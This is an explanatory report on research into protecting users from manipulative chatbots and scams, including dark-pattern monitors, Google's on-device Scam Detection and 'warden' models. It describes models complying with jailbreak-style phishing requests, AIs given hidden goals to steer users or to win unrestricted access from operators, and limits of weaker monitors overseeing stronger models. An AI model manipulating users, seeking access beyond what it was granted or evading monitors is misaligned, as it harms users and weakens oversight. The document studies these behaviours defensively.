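Simchon and colleagues found that training games and videos both improved people's ability to distinguish reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. To see the difference, suppose someone reads 50 true and 50 false headlines and rejects 30 of the false ones and 10 of the true ones, judging 70 correctly. After training, they reject 40 false headlines. If they still reject only 10 true ones, they now judge 80 correctly and have become better at telling true from false. If they reject 20 true ones,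 they still judge only 70 correctly and have just become more suspicious.

Other researchers have found the opposite. According to Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation*, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier studies in 2023 and found only a general rise in suspicion. An independent team reached the same conclusion a year later with its own data. Simchon and colleagues have a much larger sample, but Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes the method. Combining the experiments would not remove any flaw they share, such as unrealistically obvious examples of misinformation.

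### Why recognising a tactic may not be enough

People who learn to spot a tactic don't necessarily get better at judging what is true. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) showed 7,286 participants true and false headlines across five studies, and varied whether the headlines used emotional manipulation. A prebunking video helped people identify the manipulation but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. Their judgements of truth improved only when the researchers combined the video with an accuracy prompt, which draws attention to whether content is accurate, and the improvement came from greater belief in the true headlines.

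The researchers suspect that people tend to overlook accuracy on social media, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. True claims can also use emotional wording, so recognising it doesn't show whether a claim is true. Similarly, someone buying a dehumidifier who notices that a chatbot is flattering them still doesn't know whether the product is any good.

People also have to remember the lesson when nobody is asking them about it. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 3,832 participants, that placed a prebunking video partway through a simulated feed. The video reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts when researchers had written every post and the feed contained no other manipulative tactic, but not when the feed included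 other tactics or real tweets. Chatbot conversations are closer to the mixed feed, because manipulative replies appear among helpful ones.

The training may also wear off quickly. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, cite earlier research in which the effect of the same video decayed within 48 hours. They also ran video advertisements aimed at 967,640 Twitter users and found no meaningful change in what people posted. But only about 7.5 per cent of those users saw a video, so the result is weak evidence against prebunking.

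### A warning before the conversation

The evidence is stronger for a short warning about AI itself. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed a political question with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Before the conversation, some read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

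The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by about 48 per cent, with a margin of error from 37 to 60 per cent. In absolute terms, the pooled reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no significant difference. The warning did not significantly lower people's general trust in AI.

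These results come from a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. The conditions were also favourable, because participants read the warning shortly before talking to a chatbot whose only task was to persuade them. Someone who reads the same warning a month before asking a chatbot for hotel advice may not think of it. The experiments also didn't test whether people became better at resisting bad arguments or just discounted everything the chatbot said. Orchinik and Rand call for more research on how to preserve the benefits of accurate AI.

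Telling people that a chatbot has a motive seems to help more than telling them that it is a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8 per cent of participants correctly recalled a label saying that they were dealing with an AI, but their support for the policy under discussion still rose by 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 points among people who saw no label. Disclosing the intent to persuade did reduce persuasion in that study. In the shopping experiments, however, "Sponsored" labels left most of the influence in place.

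### How AI Watchdog monitors a conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a tool that can warn users while they are talking to a chatbot. A cartoon dog beside the chat window sleeps when there is no conversation, sits up when one begins, and barks when the software detects a dark pattern. The researchers wanted a character that would attract attention without seeming like an authority. They avoided a human-like adviser because a chatbot pretending to be human is one of the patterns the tool looks for.

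After each exchange, the software sends the user's message and the chatbot's reply to the classifier, Llama 3.3 70B. The classifier compares them with written definitions of five dark patterns:

- sycophancy: hollow flattery
- brand bias: describing one option much more warmly or fully than another
- anthropomorphisation: claiming human feelings, memories or experiences
- sneaking: introducing a topic the user never raised as though it followed naturally
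- harmful generation: encouraging people to disregard risks such as those to health or privacy, or stating false information as fact

If the classifier finds one of these patterns, the dog names it and asks a question that prompts the user to reconsider the exchange. The dog does not change the chatbot's reply.

The classifier checks one exchange at a time, so it should be better at detecting a compliment than a pattern that develops slowly. If a reply returns to a topic the user raised ten messages earlier, the classifier could also mistake that for sneaking. When it disagreed with the researchers' script during the experiment, it had usually raised an alert on a reply that the script had left neutral.

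The script was not a perfect standard either, because a language model wrote the conversations as they happened. Two of the researchers therefore checked 150 replies without seeing the script. Each found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 replies that were supposed to contain one, and in two of the other 99, so most of the classifier's extra alerts were probably false alarms.

### Two tasks and five conditions

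The experiment involved 150 Americans, with 30 in each condition. They first used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris, over 15 exchanges, and then to research the pros and cons of social media for a work presentation, over 13 exchanges. GPT-4o generated the chatbot's messages. The researchers instructed it to use each of the five dark patterns once per task, at fixed points, and otherwise to be helpful.

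Participants made a decision after each manipulative reply. In the Paris task, for example, the chatbot described one hotel as "a boutique gem" and the other in a single plain sentence. The favoured hotel cost more and had lower ratings on Google. Both hotels were real, and participants could follow links to check them. The researchers counted choosing the favoured hotel as compliance. For the other four patterns, compliance meant accepting the chatbot's suggestion, such as sharing clients' names in the presentation.

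The control group had no help. Before starting, the two prebunking groups read a briefing on the five dark patterns, and one of them then wrote an example of a manipulative message. The last two groups received live warnings from the dog instead of a briefing. One could dismiss a warning immediately, while the other had to type a response before the conversation could continue.

The two writing requirements are examples of cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the method to safety-critical fields such as medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first. The paper also describes research in which people relied less on an AI's suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. However, people often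 found the most effective versions of the method frustrating or cumbersome.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues predicted that live warnings with cognitive forcing would protect people best.

### Results

The table shows how often participants followed the chatbot's steering and the average share of manipulative replies they flagged by clicking an icon beside the message.

| Condition | Followed the steering | Flagged manipulative replies |
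|---|---|---|
| No help (control) | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Prebunking: briefing only | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Prebunking: briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning, easy to dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning, written response required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible live warning significantly reduced compliance, by 18 percentage points compared with the control group. The difference was especially clear in the hotel decision, where half of the control group chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who received dismissible warnings.

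Prebunking lowered compliance by about 12 points, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The writing exercise added almost nothing to the briefing's effect. Live warnings that required a response did not lead to significantly different compliance than either the control condition or the dismissible warnings.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that requiring a response may have used up attention people needed for examining the chatbot's reply, and that people asked to reflect may have talked themselves into the choice they were already making. They tested neither explanation. A simpler possibility is that some participants typed anything that would let them continue, since the response had no minimum length and did not have to address the question. Cognitive forcing also failed in an experiment the researchers cite (Vejandla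 and colleagues, 2026), where three versions of it did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

The compliance rates cover only decisions that followed a manipulative reply, so they don't show whether the dog also made people less likely to follow good advice. Prebunking researchers are divided over the same problem. A warning that makes people reject every suggestion would lower compliance with manipulation but also make the chatbot less useful.

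### The gap between noticing and resisting

Every version of AI Watchdog failed on the researchers' main measure of success, the share of manipulative replies that participants flagged. The median was 0 per cent in every condition, and 120 of the 150 participants flagged none. The groups also rated the presence of dark patterns similarly afterwards. The dismissible warning therefore changed people's decisions without making them measurably more aware of manipulation.

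Across all conditions, participants flagged 4.0 per cent of the sycophantic replies and followed 77.0 per cent of the suggestions that came with them. They flagged claims of human experience more often than any other pattern, at 14.0 per cent, but still followed 73.3 per cent of the accompanying suggestions. Participants who scored higher on a test of recognising misinformation flagged slightly more replies, but they were not significantly less likely to follow the suggestions.

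Noticing manipulation and resisting it involve different judgements, so a user can do one without the other. A user may recognise a compliment as flattery and still accept the suggestion because it seems sensible. Another may hesitate over a hotel after the dog barks, check the price and choose the cheaper one, without deciding that the chatbot was manipulative. In the experiment by Werner and colleagues, people who noticed that a shopping assistant was steering them were still more likely to choose the book it promoted.

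Flagging is also an imperfect measure of noticing. Participants gained nothing by clicking the icon, and those who had just received a warning may have seen no point in flagging the same reply. This could explain why people who had to respond to the dog's warnings flagged the fewest replies.

The 77 per cent figure doesn't measure how persuasive flattery is, because no group received the same suggestions without the compliments. If 75 per cent would have accepted the plain suggestions, the flattery added only two points. Differences between the patterns could also reflect the suggestions themselves or their place in the conversation. For example, harmful suggestions always came at the end, where participants left 18 per cent of decisions unanswered. The researchers counted these as refusals. The comparison between people with and without warnings is more reliable, because both groups faced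 the same planned sequence of manipulative replies and decisions.

### What 30 people per condition can show

With 30 people in each condition, the experiment could detect large effects but easily miss small ones. Based on a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, the benefit of the dismissible warning was between about 8 and 28 percentage points. This is good evidence that the warning worked in this setting, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

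The same calculation for the briefing gives a benefit between about 2 and 21 points, without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the result doesn't show that prebunking is ineffective. Orchinik and Rand's much larger experiments make some benefit from an advance warning more plausible, though their warning described the chatbot's possible motives and did not teach people to identify five patterns.

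The experiment also doesn't show that live warnings work better than prebunking. Compliance was 6.3 percentage points lower with the dismissible warning than with the briefing, but the difference could be due to chance. Researchers would need roughly 160 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The experiment doesn't show that requiring a response makes a warning worse either, but it gives designers no reason to accept the extra inconvenience until someone shows a benefit.

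The study also has limits that a larger sample would not fix. Participants never paid for the hotel or gave the presentation, so they had less reason to check the chatbot's advice than they would in real life. The study took 30 to 40 minutes, so the dog was still a novelty. In the dismissible-warning group, it barked about 13 times per person, and about four of those alerts came at replies that were neutral in the script. People might tolerate that for half an hour but switch the tool off after a week. A longer trial in people's own chatbot conversations could test this, and whether one briefing at the start would still help after the first few days.

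### When the monitor influences the user

The dismissible warning changed people's choices without making them report greater awareness of manipulation, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues see a danger that a dishonest monitor could do the same. AI Watchdog doesn't tell users which hotel to choose, but it can still affect their choice by barking at one recommendation and not another. A hotel chain that ran such a monitor could make it bark whenever a chatbot recommended a competitor.

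A monitor with no commercial interests can also mislead people by making mistakes. The researchers cite a study of wearable fact-checkers by Gupta and colleagues (2026), in which inaccurate alerts could turn people away from accurate information. Their call for independent audits therefore makes sense for these monitors too. An auditor could replay the same conversations with the brand names swapped and check whether the pattern of warnings changed. Without such a test, users would have to judge the monitor by how trustworthy it seemed, as many already do with the chatbot.

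Another advantage of the dismissible version is that users can ignore warnings they distrust. The compulsory version makes them respond before they can continue, which is a considerable intrusion for a feature with no demonstrated benefit.

### Keeping the conversation on the user's device

Poonsiriwong and colleagues worry, partly because of their own results, that a monitor's operator could learn which users are easiest to steer. People who reported more trust in AI followed the steering more often (a correlation of 0.22) and reported less awareness of manipulation (-0.33).

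The correlations are too weak to identify individual victims reliably. Trust accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in compliance, and participants reported their trust after the conversations, which may have affected their answers. But a company that monitored people for months would not need a questionnaire. It could record which warnings each user dismissed and, if it saw what they did next, which kinds of flattery or pressure worked on them. Never collecting those records would protect users better than promising not to sell them.

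For this reason, the researchers insist that such a monitor should run on the user's own device. The prototype does not do so yet. It is a web page with its own chatbot, not a browser extension that works with ChatGPT or other services, and its classifier ran on the researchers' system. This let people take part without a powerful computer, but it also sent their conversations to the researchers. As tested, AI Watchdog was therefore closer to an independent intermediary than to a user-side tool.

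The researchers chose a classifier with openly available weights so that others could run it without sending conversations to another company. But Llama 3.3 70B has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Even compressed to four bits each, they take up about 35 gigabytes, too much for most laptops and phones. A version that runs on the user's own device would probably need a smaller model and a way to produce the dog's questions there.

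Developers would have to test any replacement carefully. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tried nine open models before choosing Llama. The least accurate caught every scripted dark pattern but also raised false alarms on 54 of the 90 test replies, so it agreed with the script only 40 per cent of the time. A monitor like that would keep conversations private, but users would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

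## Scam detection on the user's phone

AI Watchdog is meant to run its analysis on the user's own device. Google's Scam Detection already does something similar on Android phones, looking for fraud in calls and text messages from strangers. In these scams the manipulator is an outsider, and the victim's own AI provider may have no part in the conversation.

### Phishing emails written by chatbots

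Phishing messages trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away information such as a password. In 2025 Reuters journalists and Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, tested whether phishing emails written by chatbots would work on older people. Heiding and Lermen (2025, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*) recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers knew only that they were joining a study about emails. Each received one to three messages containing a link, and anyone who clicked went straight to a page explaining the study.

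Twelve people, or 11 per cent, clicked. With a group this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 18 per cent. Emails written by Meta AI drew eight of the twelve clicks, and nobody clicked on those from ChatGPT or DeepSeek, but the researchers had not designed the experiment to compare chatbots.

The 11 per cent is also a rate per person. The researchers sent 268 emails, and only 4.5 per cent of them succeeded. As a rough comparison, clients of the security firm Proofpoint sent millions of test scam emails to their own employees in 2024, and 5.8 per cent of those worked, according to a Reuters report reprinted in the trade publication Carrier Management (2025).

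The journalists picked the nine most convincing emails out of several dozen, which probably raised the click rate. But people who know they are in an email study and receive several odd messages within days may be more careful than usual, which would lower the rate. The click rate also doesn't measure how many people would have lost money. One man who clicked, a retired doctor of 85, had recently given his card details to a real scammer, but his bank blocked the payment.

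The experiment included no emails written by people, so it can't show that AI makes phishing more persuasive. An earlier study led by Heiding tested phishing emails on university students and found that ChatGPT's worked about as well as those written by people. AI mainly reduces the work phishing takes, since a chatbot can write many variations of a message in any language and keep up a conversation for weeks.

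Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, analysed 175,430 scam exchanges posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025, more than half of them in 2025. Reports of scams that draw the victim into a conversation roughly doubled each year, while reports of scams that rely on a link grew by 57 per cent a year. Some of this growth may have occurred because people became more willing to report scams, and the data don't show how many of the scammers used AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, consider the use of AI in scams well documented but find little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

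### Why a provider's safeguards leave gaps

Heiding and Lermen also sent each of six models 40 requests for scam messages. Some requests were openly criminal, while others left out the purpose, gave a false one or tried to persuade the model to ignore its rules. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick) complied with one or more types of request at least 70 per cent of the time.

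A scammer can switch to the most compliant model or try the same one again. The Reuters journalists found that a chatbot could refuse a request and grant it minutes later in a new session. Google retrained Gemini after they reported that it had written a phishing email. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the exact rates are out of date, but repeating a request still takes a scammer almost no effort.

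Better refusals would solve only part of the problem, because many of the requests scammers make look harmless. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and draft answers to victims' questions. A request to translate an affectionate message looks the same whether it comes from a scammer or from someone in a long-distance relationship, so a model that refused all such requests would fail many honest users.

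A provider can instead look for suspicious patterns in an account's activity. OpenAI reports that it has disrupted more than forty malicious networks, and Anthropic has banned scammers from Claude. This catches people whom a single refusal would miss, but it requires the provider to monitor its customers and works only while the scammer uses the provider's service.

None of this stops a criminal who downloads a model, such as one of the DeepSeek or Llama models in the test, and runs it on his own computer. He can also retrain his copy to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't take that copy back.

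### How Scam Detection works

Ordinary spam filters mainly check the start of a conversation, when a patient scammer may not have said anything suspicious yet. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* announced a tool in March 2025 that keeps checking as the conversation develops. If a caller asks for gift cards to pay for a delivery, for example, the phone warns the user during the call.

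The table summarises Google's own description of the feature.

| | Text messages | Phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| What the phone analyses | Conversations with people outside the user's contacts | Calls that might be scams, but never calls with contacts |
| Default setting | On | Off |
| What the user sees | A warning, with options to dismiss it or to report and block the sender | A notification with sound and vibration, and buttons to end the call or mark it as safe |
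| What the phone stores or sends | Processing stays on the phone; if the user reports a conversation, Google and phone carriers receive the sender's details and recent messages | It neither stores nor sends any audio or transcript |

Gemini Nano, a small language model that runs on the phone, analyses the calls on the Pixel 9 and later Google phones. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the phone beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes afterwards to tell both people that the feature is on.

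Availability still varies by phone and country. *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) reports that by 1 December 2026, call detection worked on Pixel phones in 15 markets and on some Samsung phones in four countries. Text-message detection was available in more than 20 countries by February, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. Pixel phones also check notifications from some chat apps, and *Google To Expand Android Scam Detection To More Devices* (2026) describes plans to extend these checks to other manufacturers' phones.

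Google says it leaves call detection off by default because phone conversations are more fleeting than messages, which the phone stores anyway. This gives users a choice, but people who have never heard of the feature are unlikely to look for it in the settings.

The exemption for contacts protects private conversations and prevents many false alarms, but it may also leave victims of long scams unprotected. Google uses Gemini Nano on some newer phones to detect romance scams, in which a stranger builds a relationship over weeks before proposing a fraudulent investment. A victim who has come to trust the stranger may well save the number, and the phone then stops checking the stranger's messages.

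### Analysis on a company's servers

In October 2026 Google added an optional mode called Enhanced protection to its Messages app. Li (2026) reported in *Google Messages rolling out Enhanced Protection mode against spam and scams* that it was reaching users on 23 October. The mode sends conversations with unknown senders to larger Gemini models in Google's data centres. According to Digital Trends' *Google’s new scam defenses on Android can hide your bank details*, these models analyse more complicated conversations, where the fraud may become clear only after several messages.

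The drawback is that the messages leave the phone. Help Net Security's *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (2026) reports Google's assurance that it encrypts the data and processes it in a sealed environment that even Google can't access. If so, the loss of privacy is small, but users have to trust a system they can't inspect. The on-device claim is easier to test because a security researcher can check whether a phone sends data during a call.

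The standard version of Scam Detection runs on the user's phone, but not all of Google's message filtering does. The Stack, a technology news site, noted Google's statement that it "may also ephemerally process the contents of unencrypted messages" to detect spam.

Another new feature verifies the caller instead of analysing the conversation. When someone calls claiming to be from a participating bank, the phone checks with the bank's app whether the bank placed the call. If it did not, the phone hangs up and tells the user. Google claims to have blocked more than three million fake calls to customers of two Brazilian banks this way since June. Heiding and Lermen also favour verifying senders, because an honest message and a fraudulent one can contain exactly the same words. But checking with a bank can't help someone whose scammer poses as a lover or an employer.

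### How often the warnings are right

Google reports that its tool flags more than five million suspected scam calls and texts a month. That figure shows how widely people use the tool, but not how many of the warnings were correct or how many scams it missed. No independent study appears to have measured either.

Google also cites comparisons in which Android phones beat the iPhone. Leviathan Security Group's *October 2025 Mobile Platform Security & Fraud Prevention Assessment* (2025) states that Google commissioned the work. Google's *Android Security* also discloses the funding but counts the result among "independent expert assessments". Google also commissioned Leviathan's 2026 comparison, which covered 31 built-in features. Having more protective features does not show that a phone's scam warnings are accurate.

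Journalists at Android Authority tried an early version of call detection with a script supplied by Google. The tool gave a warning in one of two attempts. In the other, the phone missed part of the caller's speech, and the reviewer read out his credit card details without being warned. Google said it had made the tool cautious partly to avoid false alarms. Two calls with a test version can't establish an error rate, but they show that a call may be a scam even if the phone gives no warning.

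Researchers have measured the accuracy of other detectors, with mixed results:

- *Live phone calls.* *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) tested five language models. Three of them caught every scam, but on artificial calls between 23 and 30 per cent of most models' live warnings were false. When the models could analyse the whole call afterwards, at most 5 per cent were.
- *Harmless chats that begin like scams.* The detector in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) wrongly flagged 5 of 76, or 6.6 per cent. It had most trouble with friendly conversations that began with a wrong number.
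- *Scam texts from Reddit.* Lu and Butler found that general-purpose language models wrongly flagged up to 60.2 per cent of harmless messages and missed up to 18.8 per cent of scams. They did worst on the conversational scams that are growing fastest.

These results don't show how well Google's tool works, because Google can train its model for this one task and choose which conversations to check. Checking only suspicious calls should make a larger share of its warnings correct, as checking only farewells would for SHIELD. But the detector then never checks a scam call that looks normal at first.

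Laboratory tests may also overstate how well detectors work. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) acknowledges that its scripted English calls lack the interruptions, background noise and regional accents of real ones. It advises against automatically blocking calls based on a detector's predictions, since a mistake could cut off a legitimate caller. Google's warnings are consistent with this advice because they let the user decide whether to hang up.

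### The dispute over scanning on the device

Analysing a conversation on the phone keeps it from other companies, but some privacy advocates object to the scanning itself. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, has warned that scanning built into the operating system could later be used for other purposes. Software that recognises a scammer's request for gift cards could also recognise talk of an abortion or a planned strike if it were given a different model.

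Encryption does not prevent this kind of scanning. It protects a message between the two phones, but the recipient's phone has to decrypt the message to display it, and software on the phone can then read it. The concern extends beyond Google's own apps, because Android Authority found Signal and WhatsApp in a list of apps in the code for notification scanning, though this did not confirm that Google would support them.

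Google responds to privacy concerns by saying that the analysis stays on the phone and that users can turn the feature off at any time. Call detection starts only if they choose it, and the phone doesn't analyze conversations with their contacts. These are substantial protections against someone reading the conversation today, but they don't settle Whittaker's objection, which is about what a future version might detect and who might demand the change.

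Google already controls Android updates and could add a scanner at any time, so removing Scam Detection would not take that power away. But once a working scanner is on millions of phones, Google will find it harder to tell a government that such scanning is impractical.

Scam Detection warns the phone's owner, who can ignore the warning, whereas surveillance would require the phone to report the owner to someone else. A strict rule that no result leaves the phone unless the user sends it would therefore address much of the danger of surveillance while keeping the warnings, provided outsiders could verify that the phone followed it.

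Publishing the detection model would let researchers check what it detects, but scammers could also test their scams against it. Heiding and Lermen warn that attackers with access to a detector's model can rewrite a message until it passes. Google could reduce this risk by giving only selected auditors access to the model, while letting anyone check what the phone sends.

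## Warden models that advise the user

Scam Detection looks for fraud by strangers. It would not help someone whose AI adviser recommends the fund with the highest fees, because that advice need not look like a scam. In *LLM Wardens*, a preprint published in May, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a broader kind of monitor, which they call a warden. It is a second language model that reads the conversation and privately advises the user. They report an experiment with 120 people and more than 16,000 simulated conversations.

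### How a warden works

The researchers instructed the warden to step in only when it had clear evidence of a problem, such as false urgency, guilt-tripping, impersonation of an authority, or pressure that grew after the user resisted. It then sends the user a short note that rates the risk as medium or high, explains the concern and recommends one concrete action. The AI on the other side of the conversation cannot see the note. The warden is supposed to stay silent if a request looks routine or the user is already handling it well.

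The warden cannot block or rewrite a message. It does not see the first model's private reasoning, so it has to infer any hidden goal from the conversation alone. Users can ignore its advice, but the warden may tell them what to choose, whereas AI Watchdog's cartoon dog only names a dark pattern and asks a question. In one conversation about investments, the warden told a participant to stick to calculations that favoured a particular fund.

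### The experiment with people

Participants discussed a decision with an AI that played a colleague, a broker or a coding assistant. In some conversations, the AI had the hidden goal of getting them to choose the worse option. In others, it was an honest assistant that had been told to be transparent and to avoid manipulation and pressure. The researchers tested both kinds with and without a warden.

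| Decision | The AI's hidden goal | Did the warden make a significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring: choose between two candidates | Get the job for the weaker candidate, a former colleague | No (p = 0.10) |
| File access: decide what a coding assistant may open | Get into the user's whole home folder, when a simple website project needs only one folder | Yes (p < 0.005) |
| Business strategy: choose a plan to pitch to the board | Win support for the riskier plan | Yes (p < 0.005) |
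| Investment: choose between two funds | Sell the fund that earns the broker the highest fees | Yes (p < 0.005) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the warden had no effect. Across all four decisions, the AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent with one.

The warden may still have helped with hiring. Each comparison used only part of a small sample, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hiring may also be harder to advise on. A warden can point out that one fund has a higher expected return, or that building a website doesn't require opening the user's tax records, but sensible people can disagree about a job candidate.

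Some of the 65.4 per cent of participants who chose the worse option might have done so without the AI, so it did not necessarily change all their minds. This doesn't undermine the comparison between people with and without a warden, but it is less clear which part of the warden helped. Participants may have followed its advice, or they may have become more careful because they had received an alert or knew that something was monitoring the conversation.

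Wachowiak and colleagues studied this using simulated users, language models that played the person making the decision. The manipulative AI succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could explain its concern than when it could send only a fixed warning that the conversation was risky. The explanation therefore seems to matter, though the researchers have not yet confirmed this with people.

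### Why good advice suffered

When the assistant was honest, the warden reduced the share of good outcomes by 8.6 percentage points. The study's examples of false alarms suggest why:

- In the investment task, an honest adviser kept recommending the better fund, and the warden treated the repetition as steering.
- In the business task, an honest colleague pointed out obstacles to the riskier plan, and the warden described this as a subtle and persistent attempt to turn the participant against it.
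- In the hiring task, an honest committee member questioned the participant's preferred candidate, and the warden found the timing suspicious.
- In the file task, an honest assistant asked to read only the website folder, and the warden considered even that too broad.

In the first three cases, the assistant was trying to change someone's mind with good reasons, which is rational persuasion. A manipulator may also repeat a recommendation, raise doubts and dwell on obstacles. To tell manipulation from rational persuasion, the warden needs information about whether the recommended fund is better, and the adviser's persistence is poor evidence of that.

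Second opinions can cause the same problem even without manipulation. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with an AI's help. When a second opinion always appeared beside the AI's answer, people accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, overall accuracy did not significantly change. In a second experiment, the effects were similar whether the researchers said the second opinion came from a person or from another AI.

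In the third experiment, participants could request a second opinion. Those who did accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct answers, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. A warden that waited for the user to ask might therefore lead users to reject good advice less often, but it wouldn't help users who don't suspect anything.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to require several checks to agree. Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships*, tested this on a system that blocks or rephrases replies when a user seems to be forming a one-sided attachment to a chatbot. A language model checked each message five times. When all five checks had to agree, the system flagged all 10 unhealthy conversations and none of the 20 others. It wrongly flagged six of those 20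 when three checks were enough, and 12 when one was enough.

That is encouraging, but the same company's models wrote and judged all 30 conversations, and the unhealthy ones were easy to recognise. Even with no false alarms in 20 harmless conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be around 15 per cent. Repeating the check also doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time, as it might with an honest but persistent adviser.

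The 8.6 points may also understate the harm from false alarms, because they measure only the decision at hand. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) warn in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that poorly calibrated warnings may make people too sceptical of information from AI in general.

### Simulated conversations

Wachowiak and colleagues also built COAX-Bench, a set of 14 simulated decisions. In one, a salesperson tries to sell a charity a more expensive plan than it needs. In another, an AI confined to a secure system asks its operator for unrestricted internet access. Language models played every part. In the main comparison, a strong model from one of seven model families played the manipulator, and a weaker model from the same family played the user.

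The manipulator achieved its goal in 34.7 per cent of conversations without a warden and 12.3 per cent with one. Honest assistants' success rate also fell, by 14.8 percentage points, considerably more than in the experiment with people.

Preliminary simulations had shown a larger benefit. ERA, the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the research, reported that the manipulator's success rate fell from about 51 to 10 per cent in 2,259 simulated conversations. This is a reduction of about 80 per cent. The project page lists a 95 per cent reduction, but that figure comes from a statistical estimate of the odds of success.

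The researchers also tested a simulated user that had no warden but was instructed to be sceptical. It was to look out for urgency, guilt, flattery and claims of authority, ask for evidence, and delay or refuse if it was unsure. This worked about as well as some wardens, though several did better. The advantage of giving people such an instruction is that no extra model would read their conversations. The nearest evidence on people comes from Orchinik and Rand's experiments, in which a short warning beforehand roughly halved the effect of a persuasive chatbot. But a person can forget a warning halfway through a conversation, while a language model receives its instructions again with every reply.

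Wachowiak and colleagues compared simulated users with people on the four decisions from the human experiment. Any single model predicted people's behaviour badly, partly because its decisions varied too little between runs. Averaging several models improved the match but left many differences. Simulated users were generally harder to manipulate than people, and they followed the warden's advice against manipulators extremely closely. The warden had a similar effect on simulated users and people only in the investment task.

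The researchers therefore recommend using COAX-Bench to compare warden designs, not to estimate how easily people can be manipulated. A simulated conversation costs a few cents, so a developer can test many versions of a warden before recruiting human participants.

Simulations also allowed a larger test of personalisation. Giving the manipulator a profile of the user's personality and knowledge did not significantly increase its success, with or without a warden. The researchers found no such effect in people either, but acknowledge that 120 participants may have been too few to detect one. Current models may also be poor at using such profiles.

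### Weak wardens and strong manipulators

A warden would be much cheaper and more private if it could be a small model. The simulations compared wardens of three strengths against the same manipulators.

| Warden | Manipulator's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak: as capable as the simulated user | 13.5% |
| Medium | 12.8% |
| Strong: as capable as the manipulator | 10.8% |

The strong wardens did significantly better than the weak ones, but the gap of 2.7 percentage points is small compared with the 21.2 points gained by having a weak warden instead of none. In the Claude family, for example, the weak warden was Haiku 4.5 and the manipulator was Opus 4.6.

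This bears on the wider problem of scalable oversight, or how people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that a weak model's criticisms helped a stronger model improve its answers, and argues that criticising answers is easier for a weak model than labelling or judging them. Similarly, a warden can notice that an adviser has applied pressure without offering evidence, even if it could not have written such a persuasive message itself.

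Small wardens may become inadequate as manipulators improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found in simulated games that a weaker model's success at overseeing a stronger one varied widely between tasks and fell as the gap in ability grew. Developers would therefore have to retest a warden whenever more capable chatbots came out.

The choice of model family may also matter. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), language models that grade other models' answers give higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. The effect was larger when the grading model was smaller. This is a reason to choose a warden from a different developer than the chatbot's, and to test the two together before relying on them. It doesn't prove that a warden would be too lenient towards a related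 chatbot, because grading answers is a different task from spotting manipulation.

### How common manipulation has to be

A warden prevents bad decisions in manipulative conversations but spoils some good ones in honest conversations, so whether it helps on balance depends on how common manipulation is. Wachowiak and colleagues do not calculate this balance, but the table gives a rough estimate by applying the figures from their human experiment to 1,000 conversations.

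| Manipulative conversations in 1,000 | Bad decisions avoided | Good decisions lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 84 |
| 100 | 35 | 77 |
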